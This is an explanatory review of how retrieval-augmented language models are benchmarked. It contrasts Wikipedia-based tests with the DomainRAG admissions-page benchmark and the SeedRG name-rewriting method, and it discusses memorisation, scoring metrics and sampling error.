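# Domain-specific versus Wikipedia-based evaluation of retrieval-augmented language models

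## How retrieval-augmented models are tested and why Wikipedia became the usual source

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a component called the retriever searches a collection of documents, the corpus, for passages relevant to a question, and a language model, the generator, writes an answer from them. The method suits questions about material outside the model's training data, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. It also lets an operator update a system by changing the documents instead of retraining the model.

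A language model stores much knowledge in its trained weights, which researchers call parametric knowledge, or memory for short. A correct answer from a RAG system can come from the documents or from memory, and a test that only counts correct answers does not show which. The problem is most obvious with Wikipedia, because most tests take their questions or documents from it and the models were trained on it. Critics of these tests want to replace them with tests on specialised collections, or at least to rewrite the questions so that memory does not help.

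### From question to answer

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) uses the question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" to compare two kinds of search.

Most of a retrieval-augmented system's work happens before anyone asks it a question. A program reduces each document to plain text and cuts it into passages short enough to search and to fit into a prompt. Karpukhin and colleagues took the December 20, 2018 version of English Wikipedia, removed tables, lists and infoboxes, and cut the articles into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words, each with its article's title in front. These choices limit what the system can find later, because a cut can separate a name from the fact about it, and a system without tables cannot find an answer that only a table contains.

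The passages then go into an index, whose form depends on the retriever. BM25, the standard keyword formula, uses a list of the passages in which each word occurs. It scores a passage on the query words it contains. Rare words add more to the score than common ones, each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long passages are marked down somewhat because they contain more words of every kind. In the example, the passage with the answer names Sala Baker as the actor who played "the villain Sauron". Like the question, it contains the title of the films, but it contains neither "bad" nor "guy", so BM25 may rank it below many other passages about the same films.

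A dense retriever compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network produces from a text. Karpukhin and colleagues used one network to turn each passage into 768 numbers and another to do the same for each question. The similarity of a question q and a passage p is the dot product of the two lists, sim(q, p) = E_Q(q) · E_P(p), and the retriever returns the k passages with the highest values. Training uses questions paired with one passage that answers them and several that do not, and adjusts both networks so that the correct passage scores highest. Phrases with similar meanings, such as "bad guy" and "villain", can then have similar embeddings.

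On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the dense retriever placed a passage containing the answer among its first 20 results for 78.4% of the questions, against 59.1% for BM25. On another set, SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% against 63.2%. People wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at a Wikipedia paragraph, and Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that these writers reused its words. Many systems now run both kinds of search and merge the rankings.

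Finally, the system puts the best passages into a prompt with the question, and the generator writes the answer. Placing all the passages in one prompt is now the default, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), the paper that named the method, the generator read the question with each passage separately. The system then added up each possible answer's probabilities across passages, giving more weight to passages that the retriever had scored highly. In newer "agentic" systems, the model decides whether to search, what to search for and when to stop, so a single question can lead to several searches.

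### Three test conditions

To separate memory from documents, an evaluator can put the same questions to the same model in three ways:

- With no context, the model receives only the question. The share it answers correctly is its no-context accuracy, or closed-book accuracy.
- With gold context, it also receives the passages known to contain the answer.
- With retrieved context, it receives whatever the retriever found, as it would in ordinary use.

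*Fact, Fetch, and Reason* (Krishna, Krishna et al., 2024) tested all three setups on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that each require two to fifteen Wikipedia articles. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a leading model at the time, answered 40.8% correctly with no documents, 47.4% with the four articles that BM25 ranked highest, and 72.9% with all the articles the question required.

The gap between gold context and no context, 32.1 points here, measures how much the right documents can help this model on these questions. If that gap is small, the test poorly separates good retrievers from bad ones. The gap between retrieved context and no context, 6.6 points, measures how much the search helped. The remaining 25.5 points, between retrieved and gold context, are the accuracy lost to imperfect retrieval. This loss is easy to explain, since BM25's four articles included only 15% of those needed.

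These subtractions need some care, because retrieved context can lower a model's score and gold context does not always produce the highest one. *MoNaCo* (2025) introduced 1,315 questions that often require dozens of Wikipedia pages. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1-405B scored about ten points higher with the gold documents than with no context. With 20 documents retrieved by BM25, both scored well below their no-context results, although they were instructed to disregard anything irrelevant. In *Peerify* (2026), which tests how well models check claims from peer reviews, one small model reached 86.0% with ten retrieved passages and 81.6% with the single gold paragraph, apparently because the neighbouring text helped.

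A high gold-context score can also include answers the model gave from memory. Tang and colleagues would credit retrieval with a correct answer only if the model fails without the evidence and the evidence changes its answer. No-context scores do not reliably show how well a model reads. In *ListQA* (2026), Gemma 4 31B scored lower than GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with no documents, but higher than both when all three had the source page.

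Some studies mix the conditions on purpose. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, wanted to compare ways of presenting documents rather than finding them. When the first five pages from their retriever did not include a gold page, they put one in. They did this for 933 of 2,391 questions (39%), so their main results describe a system with better retrieval than the one they started with.

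### Scoring the answers

Strict exact match gives credit only when the whole response equals a reference answer after evaluators remove trivial differences. *RAG-Stress* (2026) lists these differences as case, punctuation, articles and any set phrase before the answer.

Suppose the reference answer to the example question is "Sauron" and the model writes "the Dark Lord Sauron". Strict exact match gives this response no credit. A looser version checks only whether the response contains the reference answer, so it gives full credit, but it would also give full credit to the wrong answer "Saruman, not Sauron". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Ignoring the article, one of the response's three words appears in the reference, so precision is 1/3. The response contains the reference's only word, so recall is 1. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.5.

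All of these scores depend on the answer key. Ross and colleagues began with 2,837 questions and discarded 359 because the annotations did not allow reliable scoring. In some cases the key omitted correct answers, so a model that gave one would have lost the point.

A language model can instead be given the question, the reference answer and the response, and asked whether the response is correct. This handles paraphrase and long answers better, but the grader can make mistakes. It may also be the model under test. In *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B judged its own answers, which were also scored by exact match. Krishna and colleagues checked their grader against people and found 96% agreement, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.889. *Can LLMs Be Trusted for Evaluating RAG Systems?* (Brehme, Ströhle and Breu, 2025) reviewed 63 papers and found language-model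 graders in 41 of them, but only six studies that compared the graders with human judges.

The retriever is scored separately by recall at k, the share of the relevant passages that appear among the first k results. Karpukhin and colleagues used a related measure, the share of questions for which at least one of the first k passages contains the answer. The difference matters for multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one passage. If the retriever finds one of two necessary passages, its recall is 0.5, but the generator may not be able to answer the question. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) reports both the share of individual facts found and the share of questions for which the retriever found every fact.

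### How Wikipedia became the default

Researchers were building systems to answer factual questions from large text collections long before RAG. IBM's DeepQA combined Wikipedia with databases, dictionaries, news articles and books. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) limited their system, DrQA, to Wikipedia. They argued that Wikipedia covered far more than the available databases of facts and kept up with what people want to know. They also saw an advantage in using one source, because DrQA would have to read precisely when a fact might appear only once. A system with many sources can rely on the same fact appearing repeatedly.

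DrQA used a keyword method to choose five of 5,075,182 Wikipedia articles, then marked the text most likely to be the answer. When given the right paragraph, it matched the reference answer exactly for 69.5% of SQuAD questions. That fell to 49.4% when it was given the right article and 27.1% when it had to search all of Wikipedia, partly because some questions make little sense without the original paragraph.

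Memory was a minor concern at that point, because DrQA could only copy words from the text it was given. Models that generate text can also answer from memory. Lewis and colleagues found that their 2020 system, RAG, answered correctly 11.8% of the time on Natural Questions when no retrieved passage contained the answer, whereas a system that only copied would have scored zero. They also reported that T5, a Google language model, reached 34.5% exact match on the same question set without any documents, compared with 44.5% for the best version of RAG.

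Researchers still use several question sets published in the late 2010s. TriviaQA (2017) contains trivia questions from the web, with evidence documents collected separately. For HotpotQA (2018), crowd workers read pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs and wrote questions that require both. Natural Questions (2019) uses real Google queries, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles. In 2021 the KILT collection linked 11 datasets, covering five kinds of task, to a single copy of Wikipedia, as *The RAT* (2026) describes. Researchers could then build one index and use it for all 11.

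Short-answer questions over Wikipedia remain the most common setting for RAG tests, according to Tang and colleagues. *TRIO* (November 2026), which proposes a training method for RAG agents, reported strict exact-match scores on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and three similar datasets, with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia as the corpus. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (October 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna on HotpotQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA, using evidence from KILT.

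One good reason for this persistence is licensing. Natural Questions and HotpotQA carry Creative Commons licences and TriviaQA an Apache licence, as *SPARK* (2026) records, so anyone can copy and adapt them. By contrast, Microsoft restricts MS MARCO, a popular set of web search questions, to non-commercial research, according to *RAGSentinel* (2026). Another reason is Wikipedia's breadth. The August 2025 English edition that *Tessera* (2026) uses has 7,060,072 articles, and a person without special training can write and check questions about most of them.

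When Krishna and colleagues rechecked their questions after three months, they had to drop 5.5% because the answers were no longer true. Using a fixed snapshot of Wikipedia avoids this problem because the documents still match the questions, but it never tests whether a system can keep up with change.

Large sets of human-written questions, such as the roughly 113,000 in HotpotQA, are expensive to replace. In 2024, Krishna and colleagues first tried to have a language model write the questions for FRAMES, but turned to human annotators after finding that more than 30% contained invented questions or answers. Newer models may well do better, but somebody still has to check their output.

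Using Wikipedia also makes it easier to compare results across papers, whereas a team that builds a new corpus has no earlier results to compare with. *Model What Matters* (2026), which studies a different kind of agent, uses the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia and the same dense retriever as *TRIO*. This gives their results a common basis, but they are not strictly comparable because one system receives three documents per search and the other up to 20 passages per question.

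### RGB, an early test built on news

*Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early alternative, a benchmark called RGB. Its questions come from what were then the latest news reports, so that models could not rely much on memory. ChatGPT drafted questions and answers from the articles, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then collected web pages through Google and sorted the passages by whether they contained the answer. RGB has 600 basic questions and 400 additional ones, half in English and half in Chinese, and counts a response as correct if it contains the reference answer.

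RGB does not give one overall score. It tests four abilities separately, with five documents per question:

- **Noise robustness** is the ability to find the answer among related but unhelpful documents. ChatGPT's accuracy in English fell from 96.3% with no such documents to 76.0% when they made up four in five.
- **Negative rejection** means declining to answer when no document contains the answer. The best of six models did so in only 45% of the English cases.
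- **Information integration** means combining facts from several documents. The best English result was 60%, even with no unhelpful documents.
- **Counterfactual robustness** is the ability to notice false statements in the documents. Here the researchers deliberately chose facts that the models knew. ChatGPT answered 89% of the English questions correctly with no documents and 9% after reading altered ones, despite a warning in the prompt that the documents might contain errors.

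The models are long out of date, but testing each ability separately is still useful, since a single accuracy figure would have hidden most of these failures. The reliance on news is now a weaker safeguard, because a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize was new to the models of 2023, but later models could have learned the answer in training. Chen and colleagues also reported accuracy without context only for the questions with altered documents. For the other questions, they relied on the date of the articles as evidence that the models did not answer from memory.

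### Unfamiliar facts and unfamiliar language

RGB used new facts written in the ordinary language of news reports. Legal texts can present the opposite case, with specialised language but content the model has already learned. *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026) describes a search system for 82,508 articles of Polish law, which have their own vocabulary and numbering system. Without any documents, the language model named the correct provision for 141 of 300 examination questions, so it evidently knew a good deal of the text, which is public.

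A specialised collection can therefore add two things to a test. It may contain facts the model does not already know, in which case no-context accuracy should be low. It may also use the language and structure of a particular field, such as technical terms, abbreviations, cross-references or long tables. These can mislead a retriever that learned from general text, which would lower recall at k, or make the right passage hard to interpret, which would lower gold-context accuracy. Some documents add only one of the two. A company's holiday policy may state new facts in plain English, while a famous statute may be hard to read even though the model already knows what it says. If a system scores worse on a specialised collection than on Wikipedia, the final accuracy alone does not show whether the cause is unfamiliar facts or specialised language and structure.

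## DomainRAG: a test built on a university's admissions pages

DomainRAG is a Chinese-language benchmark that takes its documents from a university's admissions website. Researchers at Renmin University of China and the AI company Baichuan published it in June 2024 as an alternative to tests based on Wikipedia (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They argue that evaluators need specialised collections to find out how well a model uses the documents it receives, and they report results from seven models.

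### The argument against Wikipedia

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers train language models on Wikipedia.
2. A model may therefore answer a Wikipedia question from memory, so a correct answer does not show that it used the retrieved text.
3. Organisations that deploy RAG often need it for private or rarely seen material, which the model does not know.
4. Tests of RAG should therefore use material of that kind.

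Nobody disputes that models train on Wikipedia, but Wang and colleagues also assume that models may answer correctly from memory. They call it "questionable" whether models really use the references, but they did not test models on Wikipedia questions to find out how often memory is enough. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on FRAMES without context is better evidence. If the worry is justified, it affects many tests. *FlashRAG* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which presents a toolkit for RAG research, lists 23 datasets that draw wholly or partly on Wikipedia.

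The premise about private or rarely seen material makes two claims, one about how people use RAG and one about what models know. Wang and colleagues assume the first, giving company financial statements and investment data as examples. They test the second on one website, by asking models questions without supplying any documents. But an admissions website is public, so anyone collecting web text to train a model could have copied it. The argument therefore depends on the pages being so obscure that models learned little from them.

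Even if all three premises are true, a specialised collection is only one possible remedy. An evaluator could report no-context accuracy beside every score, or keep Wikipedia and rewrite the questions so that memory does not help, as the SeedRG project later did. The case for a specialised collection is stronger if its language or structure also differs from Wikipedia's. DomainRAG offers little evidence of a difference in language. Wang and colleagues write of "expert knowledge", but their example questions are about obscure facts in fairly ordinary language, such as when a school was founded, how many places an admissions scheme offers and who was president in 2019.

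### Building the question sets

Jin and colleagues, who work at Renmin University, copied 1,686 pages from the university's admissions website with its permission. They cut the text into 14,406 passages with a window of length 256 that moved forward by 128 each time. Most of the text appears in two passages, so an answer cut off at the end of one passage is usually whole in the next. They also kept the HTML, the code that marks up headings and tables on a web page.

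ChatGPT or GPT-4 drafted most of the questions and answers, and people corrected them. The researchers wrote the time-sensitive questions themselves, because ChatGPT lacked the background knowledge to do it. One of the seven question sets tests basic question answering, and the other six each target a particular ability:

| Question set | Questions | What it tests | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|---|
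| Extractive | 90 | Finding an answer in a passage | ChatGPT wrote questions from random passages |
| Conversational | 49 | Understanding a question that depends on earlier ones | The team removed names from follow-up questions |
| Structural | 94 | Reading tables | ChatGPT wrote questions from the HTML of pages with tables |
| Time-sensitive | 65 | Giving the answer for the right date | The team wrote questions whose answers change over time |
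| Multi-document | 48 | Combining several documents | GPT-4 wrote questions from groups of related pages |
| Faithful | 49 | Following a document rather than memory | GPT-4 wrote questions, then the team falsified the passages |
| Noisy | 90 | Ignoring irrelevant passages | The team added random passages to the extractive set |

The noisy set reuses the 90 extractive questions, so DomainRAG has 395 different questions. Jin and colleagues list 485, which is the total if those 90 are counted twice.

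For the extractive set, the researchers prompted ChatGPT to write questions that a model could not answer without external information. For the faithful set, they also removed questions that models could answer from memory. These choices suit a test of document use, but they weaken the evidence about specialised collections because low no-context accuracy may partly reflect how the questions were chosen. The same instructions might have produced similar scores with obscure Wikipedia articles.

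### Results with and without documents

The team tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two Baichuan models, ChatGLM2-6B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. It compared BM25 with a dense retriever for Chinese called BGE. For short answers, the main score was the looser form of exact match. GPT-3.5 had these scores on two of the sets:

| What GPT-3.5 received | Extractive | Time-sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 0.19 | 0.06 |
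| Gold passages | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Top BM25 passage | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Top three BM25 passages | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Top dense passage | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Top three dense passages | 0.69 | 0.40 |

On the extractive set, gold context raised the score by 73 points over no context, compared with 32 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on FRAMES. The documents can therefore improve scores much more on this set. BM25's top passage raised the no-context score by 58 points, and the dense retriever's raised it by 35.

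Imperfect retrieval lowered scores much more on the time-sensitive questions. When GPT-3.5 was given BM25's top passage instead of the gold context, its score fell by 40 points on these questions, compared with 15 points on the extractive set. Announcements for different years probably share most of their words, so a retriever can easily find the right kind of page for the wrong year.

Documents helped less on the multi-document set. GPT-3.5's average grade, assigned by GPT-4, was 0.33 with no context, 0.49 with the gold documents, and 0.30 with BM25's top passage. The reference answers are about ten times as long as in the extractive set, so a response can easily leave something out. A model may also answer some questions from general knowledge, such as one about the differences between computer science and AI.

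The choice of score changes which model ranks first. With gold passages on the extractive set, GPT-3.5 beat the larger Baichuan model by 0.92 to 0.87 on the looser score. On strict exact match, the Baichuan model beat GPT-3.5 by 0.58 to 0.37, presumably because GPT-3.5 more often added words around the answer.

### Sampling error on 90 questions

Another set of 90 questions from the same website would have given somewhat different scores. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n). GPT-3.5 with no context answered 19.3% correctly, so its standard error is √(0.193 × 0.807/90), or about 4.2 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives a range of about 11% to 27%. The intervals for the other conditions are 87% to 98% with gold passages, 69% to 86% with BM25's top passage and 44% to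 65% with the dense retriever's top passage.

The formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. A score of 0.1929 on 90 questions works out to 17.4 correct answers, so some answers must have received partial credit. If the questions are independent, partial credit cannot make the standard error larger than the formula gives.

The large differences are therefore well outside sampling error. BM25 led the dense retriever by 23 points, with an interval of roughly 9 to 36 even if we ignore that both retrievers were tested on the same questions. Many smaller differences are not reliable. With gold passages, GPT-3.5 led the largest Llama 2 model by less than four points, and giving GPT-3.5 three BM25 passages instead of one changed its score by less than one point.

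The sets with 48 or 49 questions give even weaker evidence, since a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The margin is wider for the conversational set because its 49 items are not independent. The team made several items from each conversation.

### Why BM25 did better

All seven models scored higher on the extractive set with BM25's top passage than with the dense retriever's. Each retriever selected the same passages for every model, so the seven results are not independent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the dense retriever's training had not covered such obscure material, whereas BM25 needs no training. They conclude that BM25 generalises better, but on the multi-document set GPT-4 gave all seven models higher grades with the dense retriever's top passage.

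The way the team wrote the questions may also explain BM25's lead. ChatGPT drafted each extractive question from a passage and may well have reused the passage's words. Karpukhin and colleagues suspected the same of the people who wrote SQuAD's questions.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, studied this problem on another university information system, at a Warsaw faculty. They compared 1,851 questions that Google's Gemini Notebook generated from the documents with 322 questions from a student survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' questions 6.8. For the generated questions, adding BM25 to a dense retriever raised how often the right source appeared in the top five results from 84.9% to 89.6%. For the student questions that they could match to a source, it fell from 54.5% to 52.7%.

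Kucia and Gawlik's results show that a retriever's advantage on generated questions can disappear when real users write the questions. The results do not refute Wang and colleagues' explanation, because Kucia and Gawlik did not test BM25 alone and used a different dense retriever. MTRAG, a later benchmark, compares the two kinds of search on four collections.

The Warsaw study also found that no single fixed page could answer 49% of the student questions. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. DomainRAG has no such category because its questions were written from pages that contained answers. Its questions are therefore probably not typical of a real deployment, though its documents may be.

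### Tables and irrelevant passages

For the structural questions, the team supplied the right page as either plain text or HTML. Converting a table to plain text can separate a number from its row and column headings. GPT-3.5, ChatGLM2 and the larger Baichuan model did better with HTML, while the three Llama models and the smaller Baichuan model did better with plain text. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models that benefited from HTML had seen it in training.

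Page length is another possible explanation. HTML takes more space than plain text, and the team cut pages short when they were too long for a model. The three models that did better with HTML could accept long inputs, but Llama 2 could read only 4,096 tokens (the word pieces a model processes). In *HtmlRAG*, Tan, Dou and colleagues (2024) found that web pages averaged more than 80,000 tokens of HTML, and still more than 4,000 after cleaning. If cleaned admissions pages were similar, Llama 2 may not have received the relevant part of some tables.

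Tan and colleagues later developed a way to shorten HTML while keeping the parts relevant to a question. On six other question sets, they found that HTML gave better results than plain text. They say they were the first to propose HTML as input for RAG, although *DomainRAG*, which Dou also co-wrote, had tested it months earlier.

For the noisy set, the researchers mixed the gold passage with 4, 9, 14, 19 or 24 random passages from the same website, placing it first, in the middle or last. More irrelevant text usually lowered the scores, and a gold passage in the middle often did worse than one at either end. The effects were modest for the larger Baichuan model, whose scores stayed within a ten-point range. Random passages are probably easier to ignore than RGB's unhelpful documents, which were related to the question, so DomainRAG's noise test is milder than what a model faces when a retriever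 makes mistakes.

Adding a few irrelevant passages sometimes improved the score. The researchers guessed that a longer context makes a model trust the documents more, so they replaced the irrelevant passages with copies of the gold passage. This gave the best result in most settings. The improvement supports their guess, but the repetition could also have made the answer harder to miss.

### Falsified passages

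For the faithful set, the researchers altered the gold passages to support false answers. In their example, the true passage gives 80 places for a 2016 admissions scheme called the "Dream Fulfillment Program", and the altered passage gives 60. A model that relies on the passage should answer 60. Wang and colleagues report that the models often gave the true answer, whether or not they had documents. They infer that the models had already learned some of the material.

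If a passage no longer contains the true answer, a model that gives it has probably remembered it. But the team chose admissions pages because models were unlikely to know them, and had removed questions that models could answer unaided. If the models still remembered many of the answers, the filtering failed. Correct answers on the other sets could then also come from memory, which is the fault Wang and colleagues found with Wikipedia.

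Their chart does not settle whether this happened. It shows how often each model gave the true answer after reading the true passage, how often it gave the false answer after reading the false passage, and how often it gave each answer with no context. Their claim depends on how often a model gave the true answer after reading the false passage, which the chart leaves out. A model that did not answer 60 may have answered 80, declined to answer, or given some other number. Some altered passages may also have still contained the true answer in another sentence.

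The RGB results are another reason for doubt. ChatGPT rarely gave the true answer after reading falsified documents, even when it knew the facts. Models are unlikely to resist false documents better when the facts are obscure.

The quality of the false text may explain part of the difference. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares two earlier studies with opposite results. In the 2021 study, which replaced names in passages, models gave their memorized answers 47% of the time. In the 2024 study, which used fluent passages supporting a false answer, models followed the false text 96% of the time. DomainRAG's change from 80 to 60 is similar to the name replacements, and such edits can leave a passage slightly inconsistent.

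Admissions figures also change every year. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents are least likely to change a model's answer when the fact in question can change over time. A model that has seen several years' figures might therefore disregard the number in the passage. That could explain why it does not answer 60, but it would still need to have learned the correct figure to answer 80.

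To find out, the researchers could compare each model's answers question by question. If a model gives the true answer both without documents and after reading the false passage, it probably answered from memory. If it gives the true answer only after reading the false passage, the altered text may have revealed the answer.

### The missing Wikipedia comparison

Wang and colleagues did not run the same models on a matching test built from Wikipedia, so their results cannot show that admissions pages make a better test. Scores from other studies are a poor substitute. Jin and colleagues report that Llama 3 8B, without documents, scored 22.6% exact match on Natural Questions and 55.7% on TriviaQA. GPT-3.5's 19% on DomainRAG is close to the Natural Questions score, but the two studies used different models and scoring rules.

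Standard retrieval raised Llama 3's score on Natural Questions by 12.5 points, far less than the 58 points that BM25 added for GPT-3.5 on DomainRAG. The obscurity of DomainRAG's facts may partly explain the gap, but its search task is also easier. Its retriever searches 14,406 passages, compared with about 21 million in the standard 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and ChatGPT wrote each extractive question from a single passage. A fair comparison would split a similar number of Wikipedia pages into passages in the same way and have ChatGPT write questions from them under the same instructions.

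The larger Baichuan model, which has a built-in search system, is the closest thing to a general source in the experiment. Without the admissions passages it scored 0.24 on the extractive set, the highest no-context result, and adding BM25's top passage raised this to 0.73. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence for specialised collections over general ones. The result does show that a general search tool was a poor substitute for the admissions pages, as one would expect for questions about those pages. It doesn't show whether Wikipedia questions can measure how well a model reads documents.

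Llama 2 was trained mainly on English text, so its low scores on Chinese questions may have little to do with the subject. Language cannot be the whole explanation, because ChatGLM2 and the smaller Baichuan model, both Chinese, also scored only about 0.15 with no context.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that using a single subject may bias their results. Evidence from other fields suggests that the choice of subject matters a great deal. In *TEMPO* (2026), a benchmark for questions that require reasoning about time, Llama 3 70B scored 80.9 out of 100 on law with no documents and 83.1 with the gold documents. The difference was 1.8 points in economics and 4.6 in politics. On those questions, a specialised test has the same weakness as one based on Wikipedia, because the model can answer almost as well without the documents.

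*OmniEval* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a larger finance benchmark with the same first author as DomainRAG, drew on company reports, official websites and 3,367 documents from Chinese Wikipedia. On the automatically generated questions, retrieval raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy score only from 0.38 to 0.43, but its numerical accuracy score rose from 0.13 to 0.33. Figures from company reports may be less familiar to a model than general financial knowledge, so one field can contain both facts that the model knows and facts that it does not. However, *OmniEval* had no gold-context condition, so poor retrieval may also have limited the gains.

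Newer models' training data may include the answers to DomainRAG's questions, as it may for RGB's news questions, so anyone using the benchmark now would need to remeasure no-context accuracy.

### Later use of DomainRAG

In *RAGalyst*, Gao, Pham and colleagues (2025) cite DomainRAG's six abilities and the models' poor results without context, which they see as "validating the necessity for domain-specific RAG systems". The results support this in that models need the admissions pages to answer questions about them, but they do not show that a test on such pages would rank RAG systems differently from a test on Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues built their own question sets from documents on military operations, cybersecurity and bridge engineering, and found that no single model or retriever was best throughout.

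Other researchers have treated DomainRAG mainly as a ready-made dataset. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) recommends scoring it with F1 and a language-model grader. It also recommends checking whether a system answers similar questions consistently, which it considers important for advising applicants.

*OmniEval* kept the method of having a language model draft questions for people to check, but on a much larger scale, with 11,400 automatically generated test examples and 1,700 annotated by people. Reviewers checked 910 of the generated examples and accepted 87.47%. *DomainRAG* does not report an acceptance rate for its drafts.

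The February 2025 version of FlashRAG includes DomainRAG as the only dataset in its "in-domain" category. But Jin and colleagues used six other question sets for their main comparison of RAG methods, five drawing on Wikipedia and one on Freebase, a general database of facts.

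## SeedRG: Wikipedia questions rewritten so that memory does not help

The SeedRG procedure replaces the names in a benchmark's questions and documents with invented ones. The questions keep their form, but a model that knows the original facts can no longer answer from memory. In *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied it to two question sets based on Wikipedia and one on school science. They ran the same models and retrieval systems on the original and rewritten versions, which tests the complaint about memory much more directly than DomainRAG did.

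### How much the models already knew

Without any documents, GPT-5 answered 50% of the HotpotQA questions, 63% of the second Wikipedia set and 75% of QASC. Liu and colleagues call the second set both WikiHop and 2WikiMultihopQA, which are two different datasets. Their results tables use WikiHop.

QASC consists of multiple-choice questions about school science that do not come from Wikipedia, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of them without documents. As with the law questions in *TEMPO*, using a source other than Wikipedia did not prevent models from answering from memory.

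Liu and colleagues use the term knowledge leakage for questions that a model can answer without retrieval. They judge a benchmark by two measures:

- **Leakage error** is no-context accuracy. It should be low.
- **Answerability accuracy** is gold-context accuracy minus no-context accuracy. It should be high.

Answerability accuracy is a model's accuracy with the gold passages minus its accuracy without them, the same subtraction that gave 32 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro on FRAMES. For GPT-5 on the original HotpotQA questions, it is 83.8 − 50.0, or 33.8 points. Despite its name, it does not measure the share of questions that a model can answer. It can be low because the model already knows the answers or because the gold passages do not help it enough.

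### How SeedRG rewrites a question

The procedure starts with a question, its answer and the passages that support it. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, generated all the rewritten sets.

1. **Extract the reasoning graph.** A language model lists the entities in the question and the links between them. It makes a second graph of the passages from statements of the form subject, relation, object.
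2. **Replace the names by type.** The model invents a substitute of the same kind for each entity, such as a composer for a composer or a city for a city. The program makes the same replacements in the question, answer and passages.
3. **Check the structure.** The model extracts both graphs again. If they no longer have the same structure as the originals, the program discards the new version.
4. **Check for memory.** A model answers the new question three times without the passages. If any response contains the correct answer, the program rejects the question and tries other names.

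One original question is about the nationality of the lead singer of the Hurlingham Reggae Band. Answering it takes two steps, identifying the singer and then finding the singer's nationality. A model given no passages correctly answered "Italian-Scottish". SeedRG renamed the band "Mellow Vibes Harmony" and changed the answer to "Galician-Welsh". The rewritten question still takes two steps, but the model answered "Unknown" when given no passages.

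Liu and colleagues compared SeedRG with telling a language model to write a similar question about different facts that nobody could answer from memory. Given the same original question, the model wrote one about the nationality of the director of *Pan's Labyrinth*, which another model answered immediately. Without documents, GPT-5 answered 19% to 39% of the questions written this way across the three sets, compared with 1% to 14% of SeedRG's.

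### Why memory hides differences between retrievers

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share m of the questions and gets these right whatever the retriever finds. It answers the other questions correctly at a rate r, which depends on the retriever. Its accuracy is

A = m + (1 − m)r.

For two retrievers with rates r₁ and r₂, the first term cancels:

A₁ − A₂ = (1 − m)(r₁ − r₂).

A 20-point difference in r therefore becomes a 10-point difference in accuracy if the model knows half the answers, and a 5-point difference if it knows three-quarters. Halving a difference roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it.

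The formula assumes that retrieval never causes the model to get a question wrong that it could have answered without it, and that no-context accuracy is a good measure of m. Using the formula to compare original and rewritten questions also assumes that r stays the same when the names change.

The published scores allow a rough check. Liu and colleagues tested four retrieval systems. HippoRAG, GraphRAG and OG-RAG search a network of entities and relations built from the documents, and the fourth is an ordinary embedding search. GPT-5 had these scores on HotpotQA:

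| What GPT-5 received | Original questions | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| No context | 50.0% | 1.4% |
| Gold passages | 83.8% | 43.2% |
| HippoRAG's results | 86.5% | 47.3% |
| Embedding search results | 83.8% | 44.6% |
| GraphRAG's results | 85.1% | 36.5% |
| OG-RAG's results | 85.1% | 29.7% |

The best and worst systems are 17.6 points apart on the rewritten questions. Dividing by 1 − 0.014 gives a difference in r of 17.8 points. Since GPT-5 knew half of the original answers, the formula predicts a difference of 8.9 points on the original questions. The actual difference was 2.7 points. The same calculation for the other models and for WikiHop gives these results, in percentage points between the best and worst systems:

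| Question set and model | Rewritten | Original, predicted | Original, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, GPT-5 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| HotpotQA, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11 | 7 | 9 |
| HotpotQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| WikiHop, GPT-5 | 10 | 4 | 19 |
| WikiHop, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| WikiHop, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14 | 9 | 17 |

On HotpotQA, the original questions show smaller differences than the rewritten ones, as the formula predicts, though the sizes match the predictions only roughly. On WikiHop, the original questions show larger differences for all three models.

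The formula also fails to predict the scores themselves. Using the rates from the rewritten HotpotQA questions, it predicts that GPT-5 would score 73% with HippoRAG and 64% with OG-RAG on the original questions, but GPT-5 scored over 85% with both. The rewriting must therefore have changed more than m.

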